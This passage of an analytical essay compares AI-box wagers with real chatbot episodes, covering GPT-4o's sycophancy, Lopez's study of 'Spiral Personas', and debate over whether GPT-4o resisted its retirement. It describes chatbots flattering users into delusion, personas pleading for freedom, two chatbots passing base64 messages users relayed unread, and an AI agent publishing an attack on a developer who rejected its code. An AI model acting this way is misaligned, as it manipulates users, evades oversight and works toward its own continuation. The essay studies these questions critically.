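At the end of 2013, Tuxedage gave his record as three wins and three losses. The games he describes match that record only if one of the wins was a game he played as the gatekeeper, in which he refused to let the other player out. As the AI party, he had won two games out of five.

Two of his defeats came in games with serious money. He accepted the highest bidders and played Alexei, then an anonymous gatekeeper, for $300 a game and $750 if he won, with the winnings in Alexei's game going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). This seems to support Shulman, and Alexei's account suggests that the money made him prepare, apart from any fear of losing it. Once Alexei had staked the money, he started "thinking a lot more seriously" about how the AI might win and how he should defend himself.

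But both gatekeepers had other advantages. Alexei controlled the facts of the imagined world, and he had to leave when the agreed time was up, so Tuxedage lost the overtime he had counted on. The anonymous player had learned from Tuxedage's earlier reports that he relied on scripts, and used this to deceive him. Both also said they had come close to giving in. The anonymous player thought there was a large chance he would have lost if Tuxedage had written less about his methods.

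The gatekeepers' forecasts suggest that confidence is a poor measure of commitment. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 percent chance of winning, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave him less than 1 percent. Both refused to let him out, yet afterwards they put his chances against an average person at 80 and 90 percent. SoundLogic, who lost, had been unable to imagine what kind of argument might work. All three had felt safe, so that feeling did not distinguish the two who held out from the one who didn't. Yudkowsky's original entry requirement selected for people who felt this way.

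The 2024 game described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* fits Shulman's rule worst. Datawitch had no money at stake, but she wasn't playing out of curiosity either. She had told her opponent, Ra, that it was impossible for her to lose, and she spent time on the day of the game imagining what tricks Ra might use. She wrote that she may not have prepared properly, but that once the game started she "played to win". After about four hours she typed the words that let the AI out, and part of her still could not believe she had done it.

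Among the reported games, this is the best evidence that a sincere resolve to refuse can fail, but it is limited in two ways. First, Ra was Datawitch's housemate and knew her well. Tuxedage advises against playing friends because they can tailor their arguments and the gatekeeper feels more empathy for them. Datawitch anticipated this objection and said that a real AI might know her just as well if it could read her old chat logs. Second, she had little reason to refuse beyond her own resolve. She knew that Ra was not a dangerous machine, she owed nobody a refusal, and losing did no more than hurt her pride a little.

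Some readers thought her kind of gatekeeper did not care enough. One offered to play as gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, risking at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that no one would accept. Another matched the offer. Anyone who believed they could win more than one such game in eleven would expect to profit by accepting. One person replied that he expected to lose and did not want to compete. The shortage of takers is at least consistent with Shulman's view that an outside motive makes a gatekeeper very hard to persuade, though it may also reflect how few people want to spend hours manipulating a stranger.

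A gatekeeper doesn't need a financial stake to refuse. In another game without one, the AI party announced that a program would send the gatekeeper the most disgusting text on the internet, line by line, until he let the AI out. The gatekeeper answered, "Acknowledged." The threat was a bluff, and the AI party eventually gave up.

The most lopsided series of games is also the worst documented. A reader of Tuxedage's report remembered a blogger who claimed to have played many games as the AI, apparently against people from outside the LessWrong community. By this account, everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who declared the entire field of artificial intelligence immoral and would not discuss release past a certain point. The reader called his memory extremely fallible and allowed that the blogger might have made it all up, so these games should not be added to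 anyone's total. If the story is true, though, the one gatekeeper who held firm ended the argument by relying on a conviction she held before the game.

### From users to guards

The chatbot episodes are little evidence of how a committed guard would behave, because nobody in them was committed to refusing. People who cite the episodes as a warning often reason that if users gave way to today's chatbots, the guards of a more capable AI would too. This follows only if commitment adds little to a person's resistance, which the episodes can't show. Similarly, if someone lends money to a charming stranger on a train, we learn little about whether a bank clerk would do the same after her manager had described the stranger and told her not to lend him anything.

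The reverse inference is safer. If a person who had resolved to refuse gives way, a similar person without that resolve would probably have given way too. One good case of a persuaded guard would therefore support the gatekeeper claim more than many cases of persuaded users. The wagers come closest to such a case, but they support the missing premise only in part. Datawitch's defeat shows that resolve alone may not be enough. None of the games shows the defeat of a gatekeeper who also believed that the release was really dangerous, owed other people a refusal and had much to lose.

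A natural reply is that Lemoine and the engineer who fell for Charlotte both knew far more about AI than most people do. On this view, if such people can be won over, expertise is no defence, and the guards of a future AI will be similar experts.

The reply is right about expertise, but knowing about a danger is different from having decided how to act when facing it. The engineer feared artificial general intelligence, but he took Charlotte for an autocomplete, so he did not connect that fear with what he was talking to. By the time he saw a person in it, he was already attached. He then used his knowledge to excuse himself, building a theory on which Charlotte was as real as he was and a plan he could describe as a contribution to AI safety, neither of which he could have built without that knowledge. One reader of Tuxedage's report wondered whether gatekeepers from that community lose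 because they are too able to take arguments seriously, a weakness he thought most people were less prone to.

Knowledge also did not help the gatekeeper who won Tuxedage's first game. The gatekeeper had long known about the vulnerability Tuxedage targeted but had not prepared for it, because they treated the game as a battle of wits and never expected the weakness to matter. The woman in the half-remembered series, by contrast, did not need a theory of AI to refuse. A laboratory that relies on its staff to understand language models would be repeating the engineer's mistake. It would do better to decide in advance what each person must do when an AI asks for something, and who else has to agree.

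Unlike the gatekeepers in the wagers, Lemoine had real obligations to an employer and a job he could lose by breaking them, and he acted for LaMDA anyway. No gatekeeper in a game has given up as much. But he broke an obligation to keep Google's information confidential, and Google had never asked him to prevent LaMDA from escaping.

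## The AI's aim: trying to escape, or pleasing the user

The AI party knows from its first message that it wants the gatekeeper to open the box. It can judge each attempt by whether the gatekeeper seems closer to doing so, and if an appeal to pity fails, it can offer a bribe. Nobody has shown that the chatbots in the three episodes chose their words this way. Charlotte, the persona that pleaded most insistently for its freedom, later talked the engineer out of his attachment.

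A chatbot can win someone over without trying to escape. Companies train chatbots to give replies that people like, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. After the chatbot agrees with an idea, the user often comes back with a stronger version of it, and the chatbot agrees with that too.

### Training on approval

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them, and the training adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this process produced an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The scores combined several signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based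 on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

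User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. The launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' judgement over the testers'.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain why training a chatbot to win approval so easily teaches it to agree with users. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and they reason their way towards comforting conclusions. When they rate a chatbot's replies, they reward it for validating them, and the training treats their ratings as an objective measure of quality. A thumbs-up rewards only the reply the user has just read, so this training gives the model no obvious reason to try to get the user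 to join a protest months later.

Other training may come closer to rewarding attachment. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that companies also optimize chatbots for responses that keep users engaged over time. A model trained this way would learn to keep people talking, though that is still far from learning to get itself released.

OpenAI's account doesn't fully explain the GPT-4o protests. It concerns a version that the company withdrew more than three months before the first protest, so we can't infer from it what people missed in August. Later tests suggest that much of the tendency to please users remained.

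*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 conversations, written by a clinician, in which a user starts out lonely or curious, becomes deluded, and finally proposes to act on the delusion. Another model scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it carried on without confirming or denying it, and 2 if it endorsed it. The average was 0.91, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and GPT-5 at 0.42. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. Because the user's lines were scripted, the test can measure how readily a model goes along with a delusion but not whether it would lead someone into one.

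Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing the user. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and in the chat interface, where research assistants copied the messages by hand. In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. Au Yeung's team tested its models only through an API, so its score for GPT-4o may be higher than it would have been in ChatGPT.

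Kirgis and colleagues conclude that companies' policy choices influence these behaviours. That fits the view that GPT-4o was simply a flattering product, but it doesn't rule out that the model had an aim, since a company could train one into a model by accident.

### The user's conviction comes back

Suppose a man's colleagues go to lunch without him and he wonders whether they did it on purpose. He asks a chatbot, which agrees that it sounds deliberate. The reply is fluent and seems to come from someone who understands him, so he becomes more suspicious and sounds nearly sure in his next message. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including that message, so if it agrees again, it agrees with a stronger claim than before.

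Dohnány and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They simulated the lunch conversation by having GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, play both the user and the chatbot. They wrote instructions for five kinds of user and six kinds of chatbot, and ran each of the 30 pairings ten times. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Each side's paranoia predicted the paranoia in the other's next message, but the link was stronger from user to chatbot (a coefficient of 0.524) than from chatbot to user (0.365).

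An AI party should produce a different pattern, since its aim stays fixed while it tries to persuade the gatekeeper. But the simulation had no human in it, and the researchers had told the chatbots which styles to adopt, based on what they thought long conversations might produce. The simulation shows that the loop can occur, but the researchers say they don't know how common it is among real users.

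*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that even careful reasoners can get caught in such a loop. It uses a simulated user who revises his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even if a chatbot tells this user nothing false, it can send him into a delusional spiral by selecting only facts that confirm what he suspects.

Suppose a user thinks a theory is very slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The chatbot selects five true facts to tell him, each twice as likely to come up if the theory is right as if it is wrong. If he takes them for a fair sample, his odds rise by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, from about 1 to 1 to about 32 to 1, which is 97 percent confidence. A second user thinks the theory is very slightly more likely to be wrong. The chatbot gives her five equally strong true facts against it, and she ends up 97 percent sure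 that it is false. This can happen without anyone deciding in advance what either user should believe.

Chatbots in real conversations have also told users that their ideas are very important. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages summarized the user's thoughts back to them, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user. The chatbots often restated an idea, extended it, and then told the user how much it mattered. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy. These logs record delusional spirals, so the percentages tell us little about ordinary chats. They do show that the chatbots added their own claims of importance, though most people already tend to think their ideas are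 important.

### A persona that continues the story

A language model also tends to continue whatever kind of story the user begins. The essay *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* discusses a man who became fascinated by a chatbot's imitation of the SCP Foundation wiki, a collection of horror fiction written as the files of a secret organization. The essay suggests that someone who had never seen the wiki could find such text gripping. A reader who doesn't recognize the genre may well mistake the fiction for a real discovery.

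Stories about imprisoned machines are also a genre. Lemoine addressed LaMDA as a sentient being, and it replied like one. The engineer cast Charlotte as an AGI built to be a girlfriend, and an obvious way to continue that story is for her to question her captivity.

A persona's plea for freedom is therefore poor evidence that the model chose its words to get free. A novelist can write a prisoner's desperate letter without wanting to escape from anything herself. However, a model that plays an escaping AI well enough may produce arguments that persuade a real guard, whether or not the model wants to escape. Charlotte did return to the question of its freedom when the engineer avoided it, which looks a lot like pursuing an aim.

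Charlotte had no aim that outlasted the story. When the engineer restarted the conversation, the new version of the persona put him off. The AI party in an AI-box experiment would have remembered what had been working.

### The dispute over GPT-4o's return

People who worry about AI have argued over whether GPT-4o had this kind of lasting aim. One commentator described its return as resistance to shutdown and stressed that this had happened in real life, whereas other models had resisted only in experiments.

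Another commentator asked people to distinguish the hypothesis that the model had pursued its own survival as a goal across many conversations from the hypothesis that users had protested at losing a product that flattered them. The commentator believed the second and thought most people did too, but warned that anyone who describes a popular product as if it had schemed may be ignored when an AI really does scheme.

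The first commentator accepted that the distinction mattered and that flattery probably explained most of what happened. But they said GPT-4o had demonstrated the capability either way, and that a future AI that did plot to avoid shutdown could use it, as could people who deliberately trained a model to have this effect.

Others thought the two hypotheses were incomplete. A sycophantic model helps users do whatever they want, including campaign to save the model. One participant suspected that GPT-4o had written much of the campaign, because the posts resembled its style, but admitted that this was an unscientific impression. Another said more simply that upset users had asked the chatbot for advice and it had given them some. GPT-4o may also have tried to prevent its retirement in some conversations, for example by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers, but not in others.

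The dates count against the idea that GPT-4o helped users write the protest that succeeded. OpenAI removed the model without warning in August 2025, so users who had lost it could not ask it for help in ChatGPT during that protest. They could ask it before its retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced two weeks ahead, but that protest failed. If GPT-4o did help to write a campaign, it was probably the one that failed. This leaves open whether the model had earlier been cultivating people who would miss it.

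A better test would include people who want the model gone. One group could ask GPT-4o for help writing to OpenAI in favour of keeping it, a second for help with a letter in favour of retiring it, and a third for help with a letter in favour of retiring a competitor's model. Judges who did not know the experiment's purpose would then score how persuasive the letters were. If GPT-4o was merely sycophantic, all three groups should get equally good help. If it was trying to survive, it should argue with the second group or write them weaker letters, while helping the third group as usual.

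A persona could confuse the result, because a user who has spent an hour discussing the model's fear of death may get a reply that fits that story. To check for this, the experimenters would need to start many fresh conversations without that build-up. A strategy the model pursued across conversations should still appear in them, while a role it took on to fit the user's story should mostly disappear. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence of this kind.

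The dispute hardly matters for the possibility claim, because if a chatbot's text led people to act for its benefit, the claim is true whether or not the chatbot was trying to bring that about. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* attributes GPT-4o's effect to OpenAI, arguing that the company trained the model to form relationships and keep users engaged, and that the model did so. In its account of the April update, OpenAI doesn't mention relationships as a goal but admits giving users' approval too much weight.

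### Selection without intention

One participant in the dispute suggested that companies might end up selecting models for their ability to resist shutdown, whether or not any model does so deliberately. For this to happen, some models would have to inspire more loyalty in users than others, companies would have to keep those models running longer, and later models would have to inherit whatever inspired the loyalty. Similarly, a restaurant may keep a dish on its menu for years because diners complain whenever the owner drops it.

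Training on approval already makes the replies that users like more common. A company that kept the models its customers defended would be selecting whole models in a similar way. If many of the AIs in use had been kept because users protested, accidental persuasion would be harder to tell apart from strategy, because those AIs would be good at winning defenders even if none of them had tried to.

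The case of GPT-4o offers some evidence for each step. OpenAI restored the model after users complained, made the warmth of its newer models adjustable, and some users trained their own copies of GPT-4o. But the pressure was weak. According to *kaiwilliams's shortform*, subscribers who wanted the restored model had to turn on a setting and then find the model in a submenu, which seemed designed to discourage them. OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4o anyway, and its replacement flattered people less.

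A single restoration that the company later reversed is not enough to establish selection. A record of many retirements could establish it if models with devoted users lasted longer than models of equal capability and cost without them, and if their successors kept the traits those users had defended.

### If it does this without trying

The claim that GPT-4o demonstrated a capability, whatever its aim, relies on the argument that if a chatbot can persuade people this much without trying, it could persuade them more if it tried.

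The argument is sound for emotional hold on a user. An AI that aimed to win users' devotion could copy everything GPT-4o did, drop whatever didn't work, and add other methods. It might lose some of this advantage if users noticed its aim, since people become wary of someone who obviously wants something from them. The gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment is wary from the start because they know the AI is trying to get out.

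It is harder to say how much more it could do, because the original effect was less accidental than "without trying" suggests. GPT-4o may never have aimed at being liked, but OpenAI had used users' approval to train it, at a time when the company reported 500 million weekly users. That training may therefore already have captured much of what a model could gain by trying to be liked.

The argument fails for steering, which means moving people towards a target fixed in advance, whichever way they lean. A sycophantic chatbot moves people further in the direction they already lean. In the example with the invented numbers, it made one user nearly certain that a theory was true and the other nearly certain that it was false. A developer who wanted both to accept the theory would have gained one believer and one firm opponent. The chatbot did influence both users, but that is no evidence that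 it could have convinced the second user that the theory was true.

A committed gatekeeper is in the second user's position because he leans towards refusing. A purely sycophantic chatbot would tell him that he was right to keep the box shut and praise his sense of responsibility, which would make him harder to persuade.

A defender of the argument can reply that everyone has conflicting inclinations. The gatekeeper wants to refuse, but he may also pride himself on his compassion or want to be the person who cures cancer. An AI with an aim could appeal to that pride or ambition through flattery, without addressing his caution. It could also spend days earning his trust before asking for anything. Flattery would then be one of its methods, and GPT-4o's effect on users has shown that flattery is powerful.

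This is a reasonable account of how steering might work, but it assumes the AI has the ability in question. The AI would have to work out which of the gatekeeper's wishes could lead him to release it, encourage those wishes, and recognize when he was ready to act. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user brings up does none of these things.

The engineer is a harder case, because he reached an outcome he had not been moving toward. But he had partly shaped Charlotte himself, and as far as we know, nobody had chosen his plan to rebuild Charlotte as the goal in advance. His story shows that a conversation can change someone's mind a great deal. To find out whether a chatbot can lead people to a chosen outcome, researchers have to assign it one and include people who would prefer a different one.

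## The single act of release, and the many small acts of chatbot users

In the AI-box experiment, the players agree before they begin on what counts as release. The gatekeeper either lets the AI out voluntarily or keeps it in, and accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape does not count as letting it out. Chatbot users rarely make such a definite choice. They confide in a persona, post its writing or ask a company to save it, and anyone who compares them with the gatekeeper has to decide which of these acts, if any, counts as release.

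### What a fixed ending provides

Yudkowsky recommends that the players announce the game publicly beforehand, and that a gatekeeper who lets the AI out digitally sign his admission if he can. Outsiders can't read the conversation, but they know before it starts what counts as a win. If the gatekeeper ends the game shaken and attached to the AI but hasn't let it out, the AI party has lost.

The gatekeeper has the final say on the rules, so some results could be disputed. But if he abused that power to protect his pride, he would turn the AI party's win into a loss. Unless gatekeepers falsely claim to have given in, the record is more likely to understate the AI party's success than to exaggerate it.

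Yudkowsky's Trojan-horse variant, which needs a third party as judge, shows why partial leaks would be hard to count. Two competent judges might disagree about whether a blueprint was dangerous, and neither would have decided before seeing it.

The gatekeeper's job is also simpler because he has only one act to avoid. He can pity the AI, believe that it is conscious and accept a cure for cancer from it, as long as he doesn't release it. But most of what a chatbot user does for a persona is small and looks harmless, so even a user who had sworn never to let an AI out might not notice when his oath applied.

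### Lopez's study of Spiral Personas

Adele Lopez gives the most detailed description of these small acts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites to learn what chatbots were doing with the users they had supposedly made psychotic. She searched and recorded cases by hand as a precaution against sabotage by an AI assistant.

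She soon decided that psychosis was the exception. She kept finding people who posted on behalf of chatbot personas with oddly similar interests. Many of these personas wrote about "the Spiral", apparently a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth, so she called them Spiral Personas.

Lopez describes a typical user's progress through 2025. In April the user reports that his chatbot has "awakened". In May he introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a few words of his own followed by its long manifesto. Users and their personas call themselves "dyads", and the user's earlier interests fade from his Reddit account. In June the user and the persona begin a project together. By July the chatbot may be writing almost everything the user posts, and some users paste messages back and forth so that two personas can talk to each other. In August many users return to their old interests.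 Lopez thinks this is probably because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o.

The projects often involve spreading personas. "Seeds" are short prompts, usually a paragraph or two, that a dyad posts so that other people's chatbots will take on a similar character. When Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, they worked about half the time. "Spores" are collections of information that define one persona, so that a user can revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most people make spores for their own use, but some distribute them widely. Other dyads start online communities or campaign for AI rights. Many of their manifestos are explicitly meant to get Spiral ideas into the text that companies will use to train future models.

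In one exchange, two chatbots switched to base64, a standard encoding that computers easily decode but people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules against killing. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), her later account of the same research, adds that the messages included a publicity schedule of three short posts a day on X and one comment on Reddit. She presumes that the users no longer knew what they were pasting. If so, they had come to trust the persona enough to carry its messages, but nobody had talked them into the plan, because they hadn't read it.

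Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o. The sycophantic update of late April came too late to have caused the increase, so she suspects the update of 27 March. People seemed most likely to be affected if they used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or a brain injury, were neurodivergent, or were interested in mysticism.

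### How far the study can be trusted

Under her post, Lopez wrote that she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in total, though she was not at all confident in that estimate. She could find only people who posted, so she would miss a user who believed everything his persona told him but kept it to himself.

In 2025 she called the project stage "very consistent", but in her later figures, given by CivAI, about 30 percent of cases involved a project, so most users never got that far. After GPT-4o's withdrawal, about half of the accounts she was tracking stopped posting about spirals. The withdrawal may have caused this, but people also lose interest in online communities for other reasons, and she had no comparison group.

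Lopez found very few transcripts, so she usually couldn't tell whether the user or the chatbot had first suggested an awakening, a manifesto or a campaign. This matters for the comparison with the wager, where everyone knows which player wants the box opened. In the few transcripts she did find, the user had often begun with a seed, which means he had gone looking for such a persona.

One reader objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but said little about what the users believed. Users who thought a sentient being was in trouble, the reader said, had an obvious reason to post on its behalf. The reader compared her approach to describing Christians as hosts of an infectious text without mentioning that they believe it. Lopez answered that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostile attention, and that a parasite's host may feel happy. She also thought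 the personas had given users an inflated sense of their importance, though another reader suspected that many had it already.

The objection affects how much persuasion the cases show. If a user already believes that people should help any being that suffers, the chatbot only has to convince him that it suffers, and his own conscience will lead him to help. A gatekeeper may share that belief, but he has resolved not to act on it.

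Another reader challenged the claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, a word Lopez uses to mean harmful to the user. Lopez replied that she might have overstated this, and she edited the post. Others asked for interviews and for an anonymized table of dates, forums and features that they could check.

The similarity of the personas is also weaker evidence than it looks. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) points out that the cases are not independent reports, because chatbots learn from largely the same text and users copy seeds and posts from one another. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes the same communities, but it relies on a Rolling Stone report that drew on Lopez's research.

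Despite these limits, the posts are public and clearly show people speaking for chatbots, copying them and campaigning for them. This is good evidence for the possibility claim, although it is uncertain how much of this behavior the chatbots' text caused.

### Six kinds of act

The table arranges what users do roughly by how far it reaches beyond the conversation.

| Act | Can the user undo it? | Who else must act? | What it gives the AI |
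|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that the persona is conscious, or that its ideas are true | Yes, though it may take months | Nobody | Nothing directly, but the user now has a reason to do more |
| Confiding in it | He can stop, but he can't undo its effect on the conversation so far | Nobody | Material for replies that suit him better |
| Spending time or money | He can stop, but he can't recover the time | Nobody for time; a seller for money | More conversation, and sometimes income for the company that runs it |
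| Speaking for the persona in public | He can delete his posts, but not other people's copies | Readers, and moderators who leave the posts up | An audience, and perhaps a place in future training data |
| Copying it to another model | He can delete his own copy, but not those he has given away | A second model has to play the character | A persona that can outlast the first model |
| Lobbying the company | He can withdraw his plea, and the company can reverse its decision | The company | Possibly a longer life for the model |

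In the wager, one person's decision is enough to release the AI, and the game ends before anyone can reverse it. No single act in the table has that effect. Copying comes closest, because a user needs nobody's permission to publish a spore and can't recall it afterwards. But a spore is a description of a character, and the weights of GPT-4o stay on OpenAI's computers. Lopez thinks that the persona has the goals, rather than the model, and on that view something has got out, though people who regard the model as the AI would disagree.

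The drama of an act is a poor guide to how much it helps the AI. One commenter on Lopez's post described a state that lasted from April to late June, in which he hardly needed food or sleep and felt that the AI had become the other half of his brain. He bought piles of books on mathematics and the occult, which did nothing for the chatbot. When another reader pointed out that his symptoms matched mania, he largely agreed. A user who calmly writes one letter to OpenAI may do more for a model than he did.

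Beliefs can also collapse quickly. CivAI quotes a user who had thought for six months that his chatbot might be conscious. Then a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged its claims. When he asked whether any of it had been real, it answered that it had been trying to please him. Lopez suspects that this answer was sycophantic too.

The table doesn't show that each act prepared the user for the next. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, called foot-in-the-door, in which a person who has granted a small request becomes more likely to grant a larger one. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* reports an average correlation of about 0.15 to 0.17, which explains only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in whether people comply. In one meta-analysis, nearly half of the individual studies found no effect or the opposite one. Months with a chatbot may work differently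 from a pair of requests, but Lopez's phases don't show that they do. She says that their timing and order vary, and that she put the July stage after the projects for the sake of the narrative.

Time spent is also a poor measure of attachment. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies by the UK's AI Security Institute that followed people over time and found that they sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. A researcher who counted only their hours might conclude that they were growing more attached to the chatbot.

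Lobbying affects the company most directly, but it is often unclear who wrote the messages. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who found it unsettling that many of the messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o". Even if roon was right, the users may have decided to complain before they asked the model for help. The article doesn't date the remark, so it may refer to the later protest, which failed.

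### Naming the escape afterwards

Chatbot users do so many things that an observer who has not decided beforehand what would count as an escape can find one almost anywhere. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, GPT-4o created spiralism "to propagate itself through human hosts". Spiral ideas did spread through people, but the essay infers from that spread that GPT-4o intended it.

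Lopez runs into the same difficulty when she considers a deliberate takeover. She suggests that an AI that knew it was too weak to seize power might gather followers, hide its plans in mystical nonsense and prepare the way for a more capable successor. A foolish manifesto would fit this hypothesis as camouflage and a competent one as a plan, so no manifesto could count against it. Lopez thinks it more likely that most of the personas harm users without malice, in a pattern that nobody designed.

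Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty developments would each look like an escape, and that each has a 5 percent chance of appearing in a given year for reasons unrelated to any AI's persuasion. An observer who picks one of them in advance will be fooled about one year in twenty. An observer who waits to see what happens will find an apparent escape in any year when at least one of the twenty appears. If they occur independently, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

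Sceptics can exploit the same freedom. If users post a persona's manifesto, a sceptic can say that only copying the persona to another model would be impressive, and if users then do that, the sceptic can say that only the weights matter.

*What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion* suggests that these cases may offer a glimpse of nearly superhuman persuasion. It defines "nearly superhuman" as faster at a task than 99 percent of people and more accurate than 80 percent. Lopez didn't compare the chatbots with human persuaders, so her cases can't show whether the chatbots come near that standard.

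*Persona Parasitology* does better because it states in advance what would count against it. It treats the spreading pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. It predicts that different strains will specialize in different ways of spreading, some through long private relationships and others through public posts. If the phenomenon still looks as uniform in style and kind of user in late 2026, that will be evidence against strong selection. If single personas often combine several ways of spreading, that will count against the comparison with parasites.

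This is still much less precisely defined than the wager's ending, since nobody has said how similar two strains must be to count as uniform, or who will judge. The essay also says that specialization may take longer if few people are affected, though it concedes that the comparison with parasites would then be little use for prediction.

### Influence that the wager does not count

The wager's strict ending creates the opposite problem, because only release counts as a win for the AI. A gatekeeper could leave the conversation convinced that the AI is a person, post its manifesto every day, give other people instructions for recreating its character, and urge his employer to grant it rights. As long as he never let it out, he would win under Yudkowsky's rules, and a hundred such games would all be recorded as losses for the AI.

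That is the right way to score the 2002 dispute, because the sceptic had claimed only that he would not open the box. But as a measure of how much influence an AI can gain by talking, the score leaves out almost everything that happened.

*Persona Parasitology* describes several ways a persona can spread without a gatekeeper's decision. Spreading through a long private relationship requires a user who can function for months. Spreading through public posts, or through a manifesto meant for training data, requires the user only until he has posted or uploaded the text. If AIs can pass the persona directly to one another, they may need no human help. The essay predicts that the most harmful strains will be those that depend least on a healthy user. This prediction is borrowed from biology, but it gives a reason to keep track of acts that the wager's rules don't cover.

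Operators now connect many AI systems to the internet from the start, so these systems have no box to get out of. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* explains that a model usually works inside a "harness", ordinary code that gives it tools such as web search. Nobody has to persuade operators to provide this access, because they already want a system that can look things up, which is more useful.

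In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a software developer describes rejecting code that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with such tools, had offered to a widely used programming library. The agent then wrote and published an attack on him, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. This reverses the order of events in the wager, because the agent could already publish online and used that access to pressure him.

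A count of releases would not include this case, since nobody had tried to keep the agent offline. Persuasion still matters for things that operators withhold, such as a model's weights, money or a promise not to retire it. An AI could gain some of these through many small favours from different people, who would not think of themselves as gatekeepers.

Researchers could keep the wager's main advantage and still count more than one act if they listed the acts before a trial began. The list could include publishing a persona's text, copying it to another model or writing to the company on its behalf, along with acts in the other direction, such as cancelling a subscription. Lopez has considered a trial in which volunteers start from a seed and talk to the resulting persona for a set time. She thought this might be ethical only if they first read and understood a short account of the phenomenon,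 but she suspected that the warning would screen out or protect most susceptible people. Those who remained would know what they were facing, like a gatekeeper and unlike most chatbot users.

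## A few staged games against millions of conversations

Yudkowsky played the AI party five times. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With that many users, something that almost never happens in a single conversation will probably still happen to someone, and a newspaper may report it.

### The arithmetic of many trials

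Let *N* be the number of conversations and *p* the chance that any one of them leads the user to act for the chatbot's benefit. The expected number of cases is *Np*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none produces a case is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If one in 10 million conversations produces a case, we should expect about 100 cases in a billion conversations, and if one in 100,000 does, about 10,000. At least one case is almost certain at either rate, so a single case doesn't help us choose between them. Even at a rate of one in a billion, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one case. The rate would have to be about one in 100 billion before the chance fell to 1 percent.

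If the AI party won one game in 100,000, only about one in 20,000 five-game series would include a win. Yudkowsky's three wins in five games therefore suggest that his chance against players of this kind was fairly high. Even with a 19 percent chance in each game, he would win three or more in only one series in twenty. This calculation treats the games as equally hard, which they were not, and it applies only to people who agreed to play him. Still, it gives a rough lower limit on his chance of persuading those players, while one known success among a billion conversations gives a lower limit close to zero for chatbot users.

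### Cases that nobody reports

If a share *r* of the *Np* cases gets reported, the public sees *Npr* of them. Suppose newspapers report every case at the lower rate, 1 in 10 million, but only 1 percent of cases at the higher rate, 1 in 100,000. A reader sees 100 cases either way, although chatbots win people over a hundred times as often at the higher rate. A striking case therefore shows little beyond the fact that *p* is not zero.

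Collecting more reports doesn't solve this, because the number of reports depends only on the product of *p* and *r*. A rise in reports is also ambiguous, because once the phrase "AI psychosis" was in the news, families had a name for something they might previously have described as a breakdown.

Doctors' impressions are not much more reliable. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, told Harvard Gazette in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that the wave of patients he had expected after reading the press coverage never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, however, thought they were seeing more patients with delusions about AI, so they searched the hospital's records.

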